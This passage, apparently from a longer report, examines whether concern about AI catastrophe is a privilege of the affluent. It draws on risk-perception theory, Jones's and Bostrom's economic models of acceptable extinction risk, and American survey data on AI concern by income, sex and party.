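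Adding the outlooks to a model that already contained politics and demographics raised the variance explained from 21 to 27 percent for environmental risks, and from 27 to 40 percent for guns. Kahan and colleagues describe the environmental gain as an improvement of nearly 30 percent. In absolute terms it is six percentage points, about the most the French survey found, so the dispute over whether cultural theory works is partly about whether six points is a large effect.

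Identity protection can also produce alarm. The same survey asked whether abortion endangers a woman's health. Hierarchical respondents, who worried least about pollution and guns, worried most about abortion. Among white respondents, hierarchical women worried more than hierarchical men. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that these women get their status from motherhood and see easy access to abortion as belittling it.

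### Is environmental concern a luxury?

Ronald Inglehart's theory comes closest to supporting the charge. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), Inglehart, an American political scientist, argued that people value most whatever is in short supply, and that the priorities they form when young tend to last. In his theory, people who grew up with war or hunger go on caring about order and stable prices, while people who grew up secure take those things for granted and turn to free speech, a say in decisions, and the quality of life. Inglehart called the second set of priorities postmaterialist, and he and others used them to explain the rise of environmentalism in rich countries. The privilege charge applies much the same explanation to concern about AI, but as a criticism.

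In 1999, the sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Axel Franzen gave the idea a more economic form, known as the affluence hypothesis. It holds that people want a cleaner environment as they get richer, just as they want better housing. Using an international survey from 1993, they found that most measures of environmental concern rose with national income per head. Franzen and Reto Meyer added a survey from 2000 and reported in 2010 that concern was higher in richer countries and, within countries, among richer people. The second result matters more for the charge because it avoids the ecological fallacy of inferring differences between individuals from differences between countries.

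Other surveys had different results. Gallup's 1992 Health of the Planet survey covered 24 countries, rich and poor. On many of its questions, people in poorer countries were at least as concerned as people in richer ones. In 2008, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard York compared four multinational surveys and concluded that environmental concern doesn't depend on national wealth or postmaterialist values.

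Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what surveys ask. People in poor countries have plenty of pollution to report when asked how serious it is where they live, but whether they say they would pay higher prices or taxes to protect the environment depends partly on how much money they have. The same could easily happen with surveys about AI. A poor person might fear a catastrophe as much as a rich person does and still be less willing to wait ten years for a cheap AI doctor. That would give some support to the forgone-benefits version of the charge but none to the distraction version.

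The historian Ramachandra Guha and the economist Joan Martinez-Alier objected to the whole framing. In *Varieties of Environmentalism* (1997) they described an "environmentalism of the poor", in which peasants, fishermen and forest dwellers fight to keep the land and water they depend on. In the Chipko movement of the 1970s, Himalayan villagers stopped commercial loggers by threatening to hug the trees. Such people may never call themselves environmentalists, and a survey about values can miss them. In a related finding from the United States, Flynn and colleagues reported that about 65 percent of non-white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with 45 percent of white respondents.

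Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist, thought the largest modern dangers were changing what class means. The most famous line of his *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He argued that the hazards factories and reactors produce eventually reach the people who profit from them. Beck knew that the poor usually suffer the worst of these hazards first and that money buys some protection, but he thought that protection shrinks as the hazards grow. In the extreme case, human extinction, money would protect no one.

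Beck also held that awareness of such risks tends to appear first among people who are no longer under constant pressure to earn a living, partly because radiation and toxins are invisible and people have to learn about them from experts. If he is right, people who worry about AI catastrophe could well be comfortable, and their comfort could well be why they worry, but the danger could still be real and threaten everybody. His view therefore lends support to the first two of the critics' four claims but not to the last two.

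### Studies of AI

Researchers have begun to apply these theories to AI, though mostly to its everyday harms. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, used an August 2024 survey of 5,255 American adults. They grouped people by their answers about six harms, including biased decisions, impersonation and job loss, and about trust, excitement and regulation. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 percent of the public, and the least worried, "AI Ambivalent", made up 11 percent. The alarmed group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as worse problems than the less worried groups did.

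Rafe and colleagues take this as support for cultural theory, but the support is weak because their only measure of people's cultural outlooks was ordinary political labels. Some people may simply worry more than others, or tend to choose the highest rating, and either tendency would link worry about AI to worry about drunk driving even if culture had no effect.

Their results on sex and race only partly match the white male effect. The odds reported here are relative to being in the largest group, which was moderately worried. Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least worried group, and Black respondents had 1.4 times white respondents' odds of being in the most alarmed group. But Hispanic respondents had 1.6 times white respondents' odds of being in the least worried group, the opposite of what the white male effect would predict. Higher income slightly lowered the odds of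 being in the least worried group and had no clear effect on the odds of being in the most alarmed one. All these traits together explained very little of who fell into which group. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) likewise describes race as an inconsistent predictor of how people respond to AI.

The gap between men and women is more dependable. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023 and published the results in January 2026. On a ten-point scale of whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers measured risk aversion by asking participants to choose between a certain $1,000 and a coin-flip for $2,000, and roughly estimated their exposure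 to AI from their education and occupation. Both risk aversion and exposure seemed to contribute to the gap. In an experiment, participants read about a company adopting generative AI, with varying odds that this would be good for its workers. Women's support fell faster than men's as the odds got worse. The gap disappeared when the benefit to jobs was certain, and Magistro told Northeastern University (2026) that it therefore "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

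Worry may also affect who uses AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that concern about AI's effects on mental health, climate, privacy and jobs was the second most important predictor of how often young women used generative AI, and the fifth most important for young men.

None of this is about catastrophe, but *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* comes closer by measuring fear of "cybernetic revolt". In a sample of about 1,150, women scored 3.10 on this scale and men 2.95. The difference is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, so knowing someone's sex would hardly help in guessing their score. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing jobs to AI.

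In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 American adults in October 2025 about 16 possible problems with AI. Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities and might take power from people, ranked 13th in concern, although the average respondent was more than "somewhat concerned" about it. Neither income nor social class predicted overall concern about AI. The only trait with a noticeable link to worry about superintelligence was how spiritual people said they were (a correlation of 0.20), a link that no theory in this section would have predicted.

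The same survey can be used to test cultural theory. Conservatives were less worried than progressives about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about AI discrimination (−0.16), as Douglas and Wildavsky would expect. The two groups did not differ noticeably on superintelligence. In the 2021 study *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in driverless cars and AI medical diagnosis, whereas liberals usually see more risk in pollution.

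### Where the comparison with the environment fails

Cultural theory still gives usable predictions about who will fear AI catastrophe. It predicts that individualists will dismiss the danger, because the proposed remedy is a government telling companies to stop. Egalitarians will fear it, because a few firms are imposing it on everyone. Hierarchists will listen to the recognised authorities, who in this case disagree with each other. Income can't explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky, neither of whom is poor, are at opposite ends of the argument, but a difference in outlook might.

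Identity protection predicts that people whose standing depends on AI will doubt the warnings, so it doesn't easily explain why executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A critic could cite the abortion result and reply that people whose standing comes from being clever may find it flattering to believe that intelligence is the most dangerous thing in the world. That may be true of some people, but it ties concern to cleverness rather than wealth, and many clever people aren't rich.

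Postmaterialism has a different problem. In Inglehart's theory, a secure generation stops worrying about survival and turns to other concerns, but extinction is a threat to survival. The theory can explain why someone behind on the rent does not worry about a danger that looks remote. It explains less well why someone without money troubles fears that danger, and it hardly applies to people who expect the disaster within their own lifetimes.

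The environmentalism of the poor doesn't apply to AI either, so it doesn't prove that poor people must care about AI catastrophe too. Villagers in the Himalayas could see the loggers, but loss of control over AI has not yet caused that kind of visible damage, so neither poor nor rich people have special experience of it to draw on.

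## Economic theory on whether richer people should accept less risk

Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to build it because one of them is richer. Suppose AI will either double everybody's consumption or kill everybody. Doubling consumption would help someone who can't afford a dentist much more than someone with two houses. Both would lose everything if they died, and the richer person probably has the more comfortable life to lose. So the richer person can reasonably refuse odds that the poorer one accepts. They can disagree without either being wrong about the odds and without differing in outlook in the way Douglas or Inglehart described.

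The gap between the two depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where "utility" is a score for how good a person's life is, and measure it with a number, gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never rise above a fixed ceiling.

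### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones put AI into a model of this kind. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a 2024 journal article, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. His utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1.

Here c is consumption, measured so that today's American average is 1, and being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes living better than being dead, and Jones sets it from what Americans give up for safety. They value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. To match that, ū has to be 6 when γ is 1 and 7 when γ is 2.

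In the simplest version, the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent), because after that the extra growth no longer justifies the extra risk. With γ at 1, that point comes after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one in three chance that the AI will have killed everyone by then. With γ at 2, the point comes after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, society should never switch the AI on, at either value of γ. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so the lesson is how sensitive the answer is to the inputs.

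In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small extinction risk, because utility has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so it doesn't lose value the way consumption does.

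This matters for the forgone-benefits version of the privilege charge. Jones himself concludes that people in the poorest countries and low-income Americans would be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living, and that rich people would be much less willing. But his reasoning applies to money. Even people who have little use for more money could benefit greatly from a much longer life, so if AI's main benefit is better medicine, the rich have a good reason to gamble too.

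### One rich person and one poor person

A small example with invented figures shows how the class difference works. A rich person consumes 1, the American average, and a poor person consumes 0.2, or about $8,000 a year. Each should accept the gamble if the chance of surviving, multiplied by utility with AI, is greater than utility now. The largest acceptable risk of death is therefore

1 − u(now) / u(with AI).

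With γ = 2, u = 7 − 1/c. If AI doubles consumption, the rich person's utility rises from 6 to 6.5, which justifies a risk of about 8 percent. The poor person's utility rises from 2 to 4.5, which justifies a risk of about 56 percent. With γ = 1, u = 6 + ln c, and the same doubling justifies a risk of about 10 percent for the rich person and about 14 percent for the poor person.

| What AI brings | Rich, γ = 2 | Poor, γ = 2 | Rich, γ = 1 | Poor, γ = 1 |
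|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double their consumption | 8% | 56% | 10% | 14% |
| Rich person doubles, poor person gains 10% | 8% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| Both gain the same amount ($8,000 a year) | 3% | 56% | 3% | 14% |

The middle row is a problem for the claim that the poor need AI to arrive quickly. If most of the gains go to people who are already rich and γ is 1, the order reverses and the poor person has the stronger reason to refuse the risk. The argument therefore depends on who receives the benefits, which can't be determined from a utility function.

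The 56 percent figure is also suspect. With γ at 2, the poor person in this example values a year of life at only 0.4 years of consumption. Jones notes that this value shouldn't fall below one, since a year of life is worth at least the consumption it makes possible. Someone who values life at least that much would never accept more than a 50 percent risk of death to double their consumption.

Further down the income scale, the formula gives absurd results. The expression 7 − 1/c reaches zero at one seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. By Jones's figures, living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of America's, or $800 a year. (With γ at 1, the zero point is around $100.) The most dramatic claims about how much risk poor people should welcome therefore come from applying a formula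 fitted to Americans to people it doesn't describe.

### What people will give up for safety

Estimates of the value of a statistical life provide some evidence on how the value people put on survival changes with income. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, define it as the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 more in pay, the value is $10 million, which is roughly the American figure. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculated averages of $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income ones, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income ones and $6.4 million in high-income ones.

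Poor people have less money to give up for safety, so this sixty-fold gap doesn't mean that they care less about staying alive. The gap also doesn't show by itself that they would accept more danger from AI, because AI's benefits would come in money too, and money is worth more to them.

Whether richer people should accept less risk depends on whether the value of life rises faster than income. Suppose it rises in proportion to income, so that everyone values a year of life at six years of their own consumption. Then doubling a person's consumption justifies the same risk of death, about 11 percent, whether they are rich or poor. Poor people will accept more risk than rich people for the same percentage gain only if the value of life rises faster than income.

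Economists measure this with the income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of life rises when income rises by 1 percent. Between the two people in the example, it is about 2.7 with γ at 2 and about 1.2 with γ at 1. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) used studies from many countries in which people were asked what they would pay for safety, and found an average elasticity of about 1. It was about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. These estimates are much closer to the γ = 1 columns, where rich and poor differ by only a few percentage points.

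Hammitt and Robinson (2011) had already pointed out in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that higher elasticities can put the value of a poor person's life below what that person would expect to earn or consume, which contradicts the theory. The poor person whose life is valued at 0.4 years of consumption is an example.

On this evidence, the claim that poor people should accept far more risk than rich people for the same proportional gain looks weak. A gap remains if AI gives everyone a similar amount in dollars, as in the bottom row of the table, because $8,000 doubles the poorer person's consumption and adds a fifth to the richer person's. All of this is a long extrapolation, though, because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from tiny risks to individuals, such as a slightly more dangerous job, and a 10 percent chance of extinction is very different.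 *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that models of this kind use a single number both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much existential risk humanity will accept, though the two could easily differ.

### Agreeing about the danger

Suppose the rich person and the poor person both think AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and γ is 2. In the first row of the table, the poor person wants to go ahead and the rich person wants to stop, even though their probability estimates are the same. So if someone opposes AI because they have a lot to lose, that is not a sign that they have misjudged how likely the loss is.

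This is probably the best theoretical support for the forgone-benefits version of the charge. It shows how delay could serve comfortable people at the expense of poorer ones, but it can't support the claim that comfortable people are wrong about the danger. It also affects which surveys are relevant, because asking people how likely a catastrophe is doesn't reveal how much risk they would take. A useful survey would state the risk and ask whether to go ahead.

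The theory does not easily explain why some wealthy people are building AI as fast as they can, since it implies that they should be among the most cautious. They may think the risk is small, expect to gain far more than the average rich person, or hope to live for centuries. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises another possibility, that a few people with an exceptionally high tolerance for risk may make the decision. They would then be choosing for billions of people, most of whom have less money and may be less willing to take the risk.

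### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk shaped much of this debate, makes a case for taking large risks. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He points out that everyone now alive will die without superintelligence, and that about 170,000 people die every day.

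His first calculation counts only people who already exist, and only their years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded and gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

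That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. In his later models, safety research lowers the risk over time, but people keep dying during the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, with a 32 percent risk at launch. Discounting future years, or valuing each extra year of life less than the one before, generally lengthens the wait in his models, while a better life after superintelligence shortens it. In many of the fuller models, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the real system.

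The same formula also works for individuals. With those starting figures, a person with ten years left should want to launch immediately, while one with sixty years left should want to wait about fifteen years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If a government gives extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, as prioritarianism recommends, the best date for everyone also moves earlier.

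Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, and so less reason to wait, because their shorter lifespans outweigh their younger age. But the gap in remaining years is much narrower than the gap in life expectancy at birth. Age and illness therefore matter more in this argument than money does, and a rich 80-year-old may have more reason to hurry than a poor 20-year-old.

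Bostrom also describes a way that comfortable people could delay superintelligence forever. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they will always prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors will prefer the same. This is also an argument about privilege, though more about health than wealth. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such a delay.

His claim that people with a poor quality of life have less to lose is harder to accept. In a study he cites on another point, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated the patients' reluctance. Judgments about how much sick or poor people have to lose should probably be based on what those people say themselves.

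Bostrom also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone. He leaves aside most questions about who gets the benefits, including whether citizens of the leading AI country would gain more than others. For a poor person who would never receive the treatment, the calculation is closer to the middle row of the table.

### Replies about preferences and future people

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom calculates what is good for people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He guesses that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he has no survey to back this up. Bostrom acknowledges that what people say they want may not match their interests as he calculates them, because they may disagree about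 how risky AI is or love a grandchild who has longer to live. Häggström replies that overriding people's wishes for their own good is paternalism, which he doesn't favour when it carries a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

He also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside for length, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

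The omission has a large effect. In both Jones's model and Bostrom's simple one, a 10 percent chance that everybody dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would say the chance of everybody dying is worse, because nobody would be left to carry on. Suppose the rich and poor people in the earlier example each also put a value of 20, on the same utility scale, on humanity's survival (another invented number). With γ at 2, the risk they would accept for a doubling of consumption falls from 8 to about 2 percent for the rich and from 56 to about 10 percent for the poor. The gap between them shrinks from 48 to about 8 percentage points.

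Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives future people more weight, with γ at 2 and an AI that brings infinite consumption, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91 percent, because a vast number of future people would each live longer. That result assumes the only choice is between this AI now and no AI ever. If people could get the same medicine later and more safely, most of the reason for taking the risk would disappear.

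Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. Houlden (2024) added both in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, and a correction from August 2025 shows that pausing first is best in some cases.

### Whose risk is it to take?

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own operation, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, without asking them. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who does ask, offering the passengers a jump over an opening drawbridge that would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car.

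Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't transfer neatly to this case. If every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project, but without a veto, some people would face a risk they had refused. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports that the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for something similar, a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

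Voters would also need to know how many times they were agreeing to the risk. Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, since the risks add up. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

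If the acceptable risk differs between rich and poor people, no single threshold will suit everyone. Rich people could launch a dangerous AI that exposes poor people to death for gains that may never reach them, or ban a fairly safe one that poor people might have accepted. Most people in the world are much poorer than the average American, so anyone who thinks worry about AI is a luxury should expect a worldwide vote to favour faster AI development, though Häggström seems to expect the opposite.

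## Surveys within countries: whether worry rises with income

Polls can test the first of the critics' four claims, that the people who worry about AI catastrophe are affluent, but only if the pollster asks about catastrophe. Most pollsters instead ask how concerned people are about AI in general, whether it will harm them personally, or whether it will reduce the number of jobs. Answers to these questions can easily differ from answers about catastrophe. Someone with a secure job may think AI will kill everyone, and a call-centre worker who expects to lose her job to AI next year may think talk of extinction is silly.

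### Concern, daily life and jobs

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March, gives detailed results by household income. The table shows some of them.

| Answer | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 40% | 39% | 39% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 79% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
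| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 26% | 38% | 37% | 52% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 72% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| Very concerned that AI will make my job obsolete (workers only) | 14% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 74% | 77% | 75% |

General concern about AI is nearly the same at every income level except the highest, where it is slightly lower. Income groups differ much more on how they expect AI to affect their daily lives. Most people in the poorest households expect it to do them more harm than good, while most people in the richest expect the opposite. The gap is even wider on health care, where 66 percent of the richest group and 34 percent of the poorest expect more good than harm.

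Part of the reason may be that richer people use AI more. In the top income band, 62 percent of workers use it in their jobs, compared with 11 percent in the bottom band, and 38 percent of the poorest group have never used an AI tool. This resembles the white male effect, in which the people who run a technology and profit from it see less danger in it. Even so, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI.

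Other polls show the same pattern. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 43 percent of voters had a favourable view of AI, rising to 54 percent in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. A year earlier, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60 percent of people in its top income band expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 30 percent expected more harm. By March 2026 those figures were 52 and 41 percent. Rich Americans have become less positive about AI, as has everybody else, but they started out much more hopeful.

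Worry about jobs is less clearly related to income. Most people in every income band expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as do most Americans in YouGov (2026). Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten said the same in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup. Poorer workers are more likely to be very concerned about their own jobs, but when the "somewhat concerned" are included, the lower three bands are almost equal at 30 to 32 percent, and only the top band is lower, at 21 percent. White-collar workers are more likely than blue-collar workers to have some concern about their own jobs (32 percent against 22). So this worry seems to depend on what AI can do at least as much as on income.

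The top band is probably small, which makes its figures rough. Quinnipiac University (2026) gives margins of error for subgroups only on request, so the group sizes used here are invented. If 140 of the 1,397 people were in the top band and 460 in the bottom one, scaling up the poll's overall margin of 3.3 points implies that a gap between the two bands would have to be about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gaps on daily life, 19 and 26 points, are well above that. The 9-point gap in strong concern is below it, so the safest reading is that general concern is about the same at every income.

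These results fit the distraction version as far as present harms go, since richer people do expect less everyday harm from AI, at least to themselves. But people with more education worry more about at least one present harm, AI's effect on the environment. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 45 percent of college graduates were concerned about it, compared with 25 percent of people without a high-school degree.

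The forgone-benefits version fits the survey data less well. If poorer Americans were impatient for AI, they should be less keen on regulating it, but about three quarters of people in every income band think the government isn't doing enough. Judging by their answers on health care, poorer Americans don't seem to expect the benefits either. They could be wrong about that, and someone like Andreessen would presumably say they are, but it would still be awkward to present the case against delay as what poor people want.

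### Holding other traits constant

Richer people tend to have more education than poorer people and differ from them in age and politics, so a crosstab of concern by income may reflect those traits rather than income. The usual remedy is regression, which estimates how concern changes with one trait while holding the others constant.

Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans and found no effect of income or social class on overall concern. The regression included both along with ten other traits, among them age, sex, education, politics and knowledge of AI. All twelve together explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern between people, so using them to guess how worried someone was would work little better than guessing the average every time.

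*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* has the opposite result. In its May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults, higher income went with greater general concern. This is the best regression evidence for the charge, but the concerns were about various outcomes of AI, so a high score needn't mean fear of catastrophe. The regression also held constant people's experience with ChatGPT, trust in science and enthusiasm for innovation. If higher income makes people more enthusiastic about innovation, and that enthusiasm makes them less worried, holding enthusiasm constant hides this effect of income. The remaining association between income and concern could then be positive even if richer people are no more worried overall.

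Even so, the result shouldn't be dismissed, because Rafe and colleagues found in another American survey from 2024 that people with higher incomes were slightly less likely to be in the least worried group. The 2026 polls suggest that concern is flat or falls with income, while the 2024 regressions suggest that it may rise a little. None of them shows a large effect.

Concern now varies more with sex and party than with income. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned about AI, as were 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans. The party gap looks recent. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found no difference in general concern by party, and Travis M.'s data from October 2025 showed none by politics. According to Rutgers, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the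 public interest, but by August 2026 the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans.

### Fear of extinction

A later Quinnipiac poll, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Splitting those answers by household income would be the most direct test of whether the affluent worry most, but the income tables for this poll could not be obtained. The March tables cannot replace them, because a person can expect AI to be useful in daily life and still think it might end in disaster.

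Far fewer than 73 percent of Americans are rich, so many people who aren't rich must share the concern, which weakens part of the charge. But the total can't rule out that richer people share it more often.

Travis M.'s survey offers some indirect evidence. It found no noticeable link between income and worry about superintelligence. With 403 people, it could easily have missed a weak link, but it would probably have detected a strong one. The survey also bears on whether people who fear superintelligence neglect other harms. Every pair of the 16 concerns was positively correlated (0.48 on average), so people who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about scams, bias and lost jobs. Some of this will be due to people who choose high answers to everything, but if concern about superintelligence usually displaced concern about bias, we wouldn't expect the two to rise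 together.

A YouGov survey from March 2026 makes it possible to compare people who have worked in the technology industry, many of whom are well paid, with the public. Among them, 43 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race and 51 percent were not. The figures for all Americans were 41 and 45 percent. Closeness to the industry seems to give people an opinion without making them much more likely to be afraid. (YouGov asked about technology in general, so some of these people may have had nuclear weapons in mind.)

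Fear of AI has also changed faster than incomes do. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61 percent, while conservatives were at 44. Liberals did not become much richer than conservatives in those three years, so the rise must have another cause, perhaps events in AI or the politics around it.

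### Voters and Harvard students

If comfort produced worry about AI catastrophe, we would expect to find it at Harvard. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024) reports that 40 percent of 326 students surveyed there thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Half of the students were worried about their job prospects, and half about economic inequality.

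Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the students' 40 percent with a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, taken in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute. They write that both surveys used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Seventy percent of the voters agreed with it, so the students, who generally come from richer families than the average voter, were much less likely to agree.

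This is the reverse of what the charge predicts, but the comparison is loose. The surveys were about a year apart, and Kestin and Soares warn that the populations and circumstances differed. The students were nearly all young, and only 273 of them answered this question. They may also have been readier than the average voter to dispute a survey statement. The 30-point gap makes it hard to believe that privilege strongly raises agreement, but it doesn't show that privilege lowers it.

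Kestin and Soares also collected their own data at Harvard, in March 2026, from people who came to hear Soares talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93 percent agreed with the statement beforehand. Only four were undergraduates, and about a quarter worked in science outside universities. The sample doesn't show what people at Harvard think in general, since people who go to such a talk tend to be interested in the subject. But it may help explain why the charge seems so plausible. A critic who meets worried people mostly at events like this will meet many educated professionals, whatever the public thinks.

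### Agreeing with a pollster and caring

In 2026 the share of Americans who feared that AI would destroy humanity was 27 percent, about two-thirds, or 73 percent, depending on the poll. The 27 percent called extinction likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, which Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. The 73 percent figure comes from Quinnipiac.

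These numbers are compatible, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call it unlikely and still be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac's question also covers more than AI escaping human control. In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own, so the 73 percent can't all be people who share Yudkowsky's fears. Still, most Americans have some worry about AI doing harm on its own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September.

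Wording can even lead people to give inconsistent answers. In March, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and found 52 percent concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", the figure was 56 percent. Losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so it can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason. Mentioning AI seems to have made a few more people say they were concerned.

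It is also easy to tell a pollster that one is concerned. When *The Argument* asked voters for their two most important issues, only 6 percent named AI. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. About 2 percent thought it likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the people who gave AI priority had some other reason. Voters can evidently agree that preventing extinction should be a "global priority", as 70 percent did in 2023, without making it a priority of their own.

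Jain's explanation is that the danger seems theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and then their opinions can change quickly. For example, the voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already advanced furthest. Alternatively, some voters may not know what a politician could do about extinction, and others may have said "likely" without having thought about it before or since.

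Travis M. found a similar gap between people's concern for society and their concern for themselves. While 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, only 35 percent were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent were more concerned for society than for themselves, and 2.4 percent were more concerned for themselves. Extinction would affect everybody personally, but people may think of it as a risk to society rather than to themselves.

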